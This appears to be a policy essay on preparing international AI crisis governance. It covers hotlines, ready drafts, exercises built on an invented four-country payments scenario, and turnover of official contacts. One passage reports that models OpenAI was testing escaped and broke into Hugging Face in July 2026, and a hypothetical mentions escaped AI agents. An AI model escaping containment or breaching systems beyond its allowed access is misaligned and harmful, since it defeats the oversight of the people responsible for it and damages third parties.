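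But they also list many failures. Washington and Beijing agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998. A year later, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. When the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022, neither Milley nor the defence secretary could reach a Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values negotiating these channels more than using them. They recommend quieter contacts that neither side would bother to cancel, like the talks the two countries kept up from the 1950s until 1971 without recognising each other.

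### The case for preparing for a shock

Contacts of this kind don't limit what anyone builds. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the US–China steps of September 2026 as confidence-building rather than arms control, since they include no enforcement or verification. People who want binding rules may therefore have to prepare proposals and wait until governments are frightened enough to accept them.

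*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a Chatham House paper based partly on interviews with crisis experts, gives the fullest version of this argument. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding agreement is nearly impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to accept treaty limits on its companies when it could regulate them at home, and China won't let outsiders inspect its models' weights. Governments also lack the means to check compliance. Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

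A disaster could change this by making inaction worse for governments than agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as an example. Governments adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

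Negotiators could work from guidelines on notification and assistance that the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up before the accident. They limited the convention to accidents with cross-border effects, though the IAEA session that adopted it noted that several states wanted notice of all accidents that mattered for radiation safety.

#### Three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three later crises to find out when a shock leads to useful change:

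| Crisis | What helped or hindered agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks could act quickly | The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, 2017 | This ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but a researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally |
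| Covid-19 | Governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccine, and WHO had no power to enforce anything | The pandemic agreement has weak or missing commitments on vaccine access and funding |

A Chatham House paper concludes that a shock is most likely to bring lasting change if nobody can deny the harm, it hurts the major powers about equally, people trust the experts in that field, and a body already exists to coordinate the response. Governments can't choose the shock, but they can prepare to present it as a shared threat, settle who has authority, keep legal and diplomatic routes open, and give the main players reasons to stick to a deal. The paper's conclusion adds technical tools to these preparations, such as ways to shut down a model.

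The payments crisis is a mixed case by this standard. Finance has experts and institutions that people are used to obeying, and all four countries suffer. But Delmora suffers most, and Arland and Corvia each have evidence implicating the other.

#### How much three cases can prove

The advice is sensible, but the comparison gives it only weak support. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three crises can cover at most three of those combinations. Wilkinson and colleagues also knew how each crisis had ended when they chose the conditions. For example, WHO existed long before Covid-19 and had rules for health emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues explain its failure by saying that it was already weak, which is probably true. But a government preparing for an AI crisis needs to know beforehand how strong an institution must be.

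Only the financial crisis led to major international reform, and that reform, Basel III, is a set of standards that countries write into their own laws, not a treaty. It is therefore poor evidence that a shock makes *binding* agreement possible. Chernobyl, which gets much less space in the paper, is better evidence.

The bigger gap is that every case the paper studies is a crisis. To show that agreement needs a shock, it would also have to examine agreements made without one, such as the 2016 Kigali agreement, which it mentions. Governments agreed there to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in cooling and warm the climate. A draft led by the United States had been ready for years, and no sudden disaster set off the agreement. This example supports having a draft ready but weakens the case for waiting for a crisis.

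AI has already provided a modest test of whether an incident pushes governments to cooperate. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The US–China channel announced two months later is voluntary, and Xiao notes that the two presidents had already agreed in May, before the breach, to hold an AI dialogue. A worse incident might lead to stronger commitments, but nobody knows how much worse it would have to be.

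### Agreements ready in a drawer

A ready draft may be worth having whether or not a crisis is needed. Chatham House sets three requirements:

- The core is settled in advance, including what the agreement covers, the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle breaches.
- The rest comes in parts that governments can add or leave out to suit the crisis.
- Governments can carry it out and monitor it at least partly through bodies and powers that already exist.

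In the payments crisis, Arland's core commitment could be to suspend any AI agent made by its companies for up to 24 hours if two other governments ask. Emergency loans and the sharing of payment records could be optional. The central banks, which already supervise the banks, would check that the agent was suspended.

British bank rescues give better evidence for this than Kigali does. Exercises run by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator from 2004 showed that nobody had settled how to wind up a large failing bank or who would do it. The National Audit Office (2009) found that the Treasury hadn't treated this as a priority while the economy was doing well. The Treasury began a project on the problem only in early 2007, with a consultation paper due that autumn. In September savers queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, and the government took about five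 months to nationalise it.

When Bradford & Bingley got into trouble in September 2008, the Treasury moved much faster. A law passed earlier that year had already given it the necessary powers, which the auditors call crucial, but it had also been watching the bank and had learned from Northern Rock. The Treasury was also using its own government's powers, which is far easier than getting four governments to sign an agreement. Still, the exercises had identified the right gap three years early, and a law drafted in advance could have saved months.

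Wilkinson and colleagues discuss exercises only briefly, mainly as practice in framing a crisis for the public and working through disagreements. They report that their interviewees valued exercises, which doesn't show that exercises work. Exercises might be better used to test the drafts. The organisers of the payments exercise could give one set of players the draft at 17:00 and have another set start from a blank page. If the first set agreed by 17:20 and the second was still arguing at 18:00, the draft would look useful, though a single pair of games couldn't prove it. If both sets failed because no central bank could lend without its parliament's approval, the lawyers would know to work on that requirement next.

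### The case against both

A sceptic would say that Belmark's official is about to spend 200 days preparing to respond to an AI emergency rather than prevent one. Belmark can use a hotline to warn Corvia that AI agents have escaped, and a treaty drafted in advance can help afterwards, but neither stops a company from releasing the agents. That requires limits, such as tests that a model has to pass before release, and somebody has to negotiate them.

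Crisis tools might even encourage risk-taking. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, believing they make American forces bolder near China. Similarly, a minister could approve a dangerous AI release because a shutdown exercise went well. British officials had held exercises for three years before the Northern Rock crisis, and could easily have mistaken that for being prepared.

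The sceptic can also fairly argue against Chatham House that a shock large enough to force agreement might kill many people or do damage that no agreement could reverse. Wilkinson and colleagues don't dispute this. They say crises aren't desirable and call their own approach "explicitly second-best".

Days saved on exercises would not necessarily produce limits. If Washington and Beijing won't accept inspections, another 100 days of Belmark's time will hardly persuade them. But if every government believes that limits are impossible and plans only for the aftermath, nobody will notice when they become possible. Belmark should therefore set aside some days for negotiating limits before it divides up the rest. It should also watch how much time large exercises take, because a phone test takes an afternoon and displaces almost no other work, while a large multinational event can take up most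 of an official's year.

### Where one exercise serves both aims

Steady contact and crisis preparation need many of the same things. The definition of "suspend" from the payments exercise can go into both the duty officers' glossary and the draft agreement. The person who answers a routine question in March may also pass on the draft in November, over the same line.

An exercise can also be easier to approve if it is linked to an existing contact channel. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces how UN members negotiated their directory of cyber contacts. Early proposals for simulations and test messages got little support, but they gained more once governments saw them as ways to make the directory work. A nervous ministry may accept a "channel test with a short scenario" sooner than an "international AI crisis exercise", even if the two are nearly the same.

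### Where the aims conflict

Governments build confidence by sharing information, but they need to keep their negotiating limits secret. Belmark can tell Corvia how it defines a serious incident, but it shouldn't reveal that it would lend Delmora twice its opening offer, or that it would cut Corvia off after six hours of failed payments. The four governments could work through the shared draft in a joint exercise, and each could rehearse its fallback positions privately.

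Wide membership slows agreement. UN experts first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises in 2013, and a directory of them opened 11 years later. Some delegations opposed even a common glossary because they expected the work to take a long time and fail, and members settled for sharing their national definitions voluntarily. Four governments could probably agree on a dozen terms in a few weeks. But small groups write rules that suit themselves. Chatham House points out that many poorer countries hurt by the 2008 crisis had little say in the financial rules that followed. Arland, Belmark and Corvia might finish a draft sooner without Delmora, but that draft might leave out emergency cash.

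The hardest conflict to resolve is over how senior the participants should be. Junior staff have time to practise and may stay in post after a minister has gone, but they often lack the authority to make decisions. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials generally won't talk to Washington in a crisis until the top leaders have chosen a response, which can take days, and that a junior official who talked sooner could face accusations of foreign influence. Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities.

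The person who stays in post across administrations, the person who makes the decisions and the person who understands the AI model may be three different people. An exercise could involve the long-serving official and the technical expert throughout, and bring in the decision-maker for the last half hour, when there is something to approve. Freeman and McFarland would also like the US government to appoint a non-political coordinator for China who stays in post when the president changes.

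### How often to repeat

Suppose an exercise creates 20 pairs of contacts, each with one official from either side, and a quarter of the officials on each side leave every year. A pair remains intact only if both officials stay, so the chance that it lasts one year is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that it lasts two years is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32%.

| Time since the exercise | Original pairs left out of 20 |
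|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 |
| 1 year | 11 |
| 2 years | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 |
| 5 years | 1 |

This assumes that people leave independently of one another and at a steady rate. In practice, officials leave in groups after an election or a reorganisation, and a whole contact list can become useless within a month. At the assumed turnover rate, the governments would have to repeat the exercise about every 14 months to keep at least half the pairs. They could wait more than three years if only 10% of officials left each year, but only eight months if 40% did.

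At this rate, few of the original pairs would be left by the IAEA's next full nuclear rehearsal. The IAEA's simplest exercise also confirms the registered contact details, so the agency doesn't rely on full rehearsals to keep them current. UNIDIR's (2023) survey of existing contact networks for cyber incidents also advises their secretariats to ask for updates regularly.

Quarterly tests would keep many more of the payments exercise's contacts working. With a yearly exercise alone, the number of working pairs would fall from 20 to about 11 before the next one, and average about 15. If a test every three months found each missing person and added a successor, the number would never fall much below 17 and would average nearly 19. However, the successors would have spoken to their counterparts only by phone. By the end of the year, only about 11 pairs would have taken part in the exercise together,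 so the tests would preserve working contacts much better than shared expectations.

#### With one year left, or ten

The right mix depends on how much time remains before AI becomes far more capable. Suppose a new exercise takes nine months to organise. If 12 months remain, the players will have only three months to use what they learned, while channel tests could start next week. If ten years remain, the nine months hardly matter, but almost none of the original pairs of contacts will last the decade, so the lessons have to go into manuals and handover notes.

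Belmark might divide its official's 200 days like this. The invented figures assume that a channel test takes three days, including correcting the list, and that a new exercise takes 80. With one year left, Belmark reuses the payments scenario, which cuts the exercise to 40 days and lets the four governments play within three months.

| Work | One year left | Each year, with ten years left |
|---|---|---|
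| Channel tests | 24 days (8 tests) | 12 days (4 tests) |
| Joint exercise | 40 days | 80 days |
| Draft agreements | 60 days | 30 days |
| Negotiating limits | 76 days | 78 days |

Belmark spends more time on the drafts in the short case because it may need them soon and has none. In the long case it can write them gradually and revise them after each exercise. The share for negotiating limits barely changes, because Belmark sets it aside first. A government that thinks limits are achievable should increase that share and take the days from the exercise, but keep the channel tests, which take little time and would still be useful under a treaty.

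Belmark won't know which column applies to it, but it needs the channel tests and a one-page draft in either case. It could start with those and wait a few months before committing 80 days to a new exercise.
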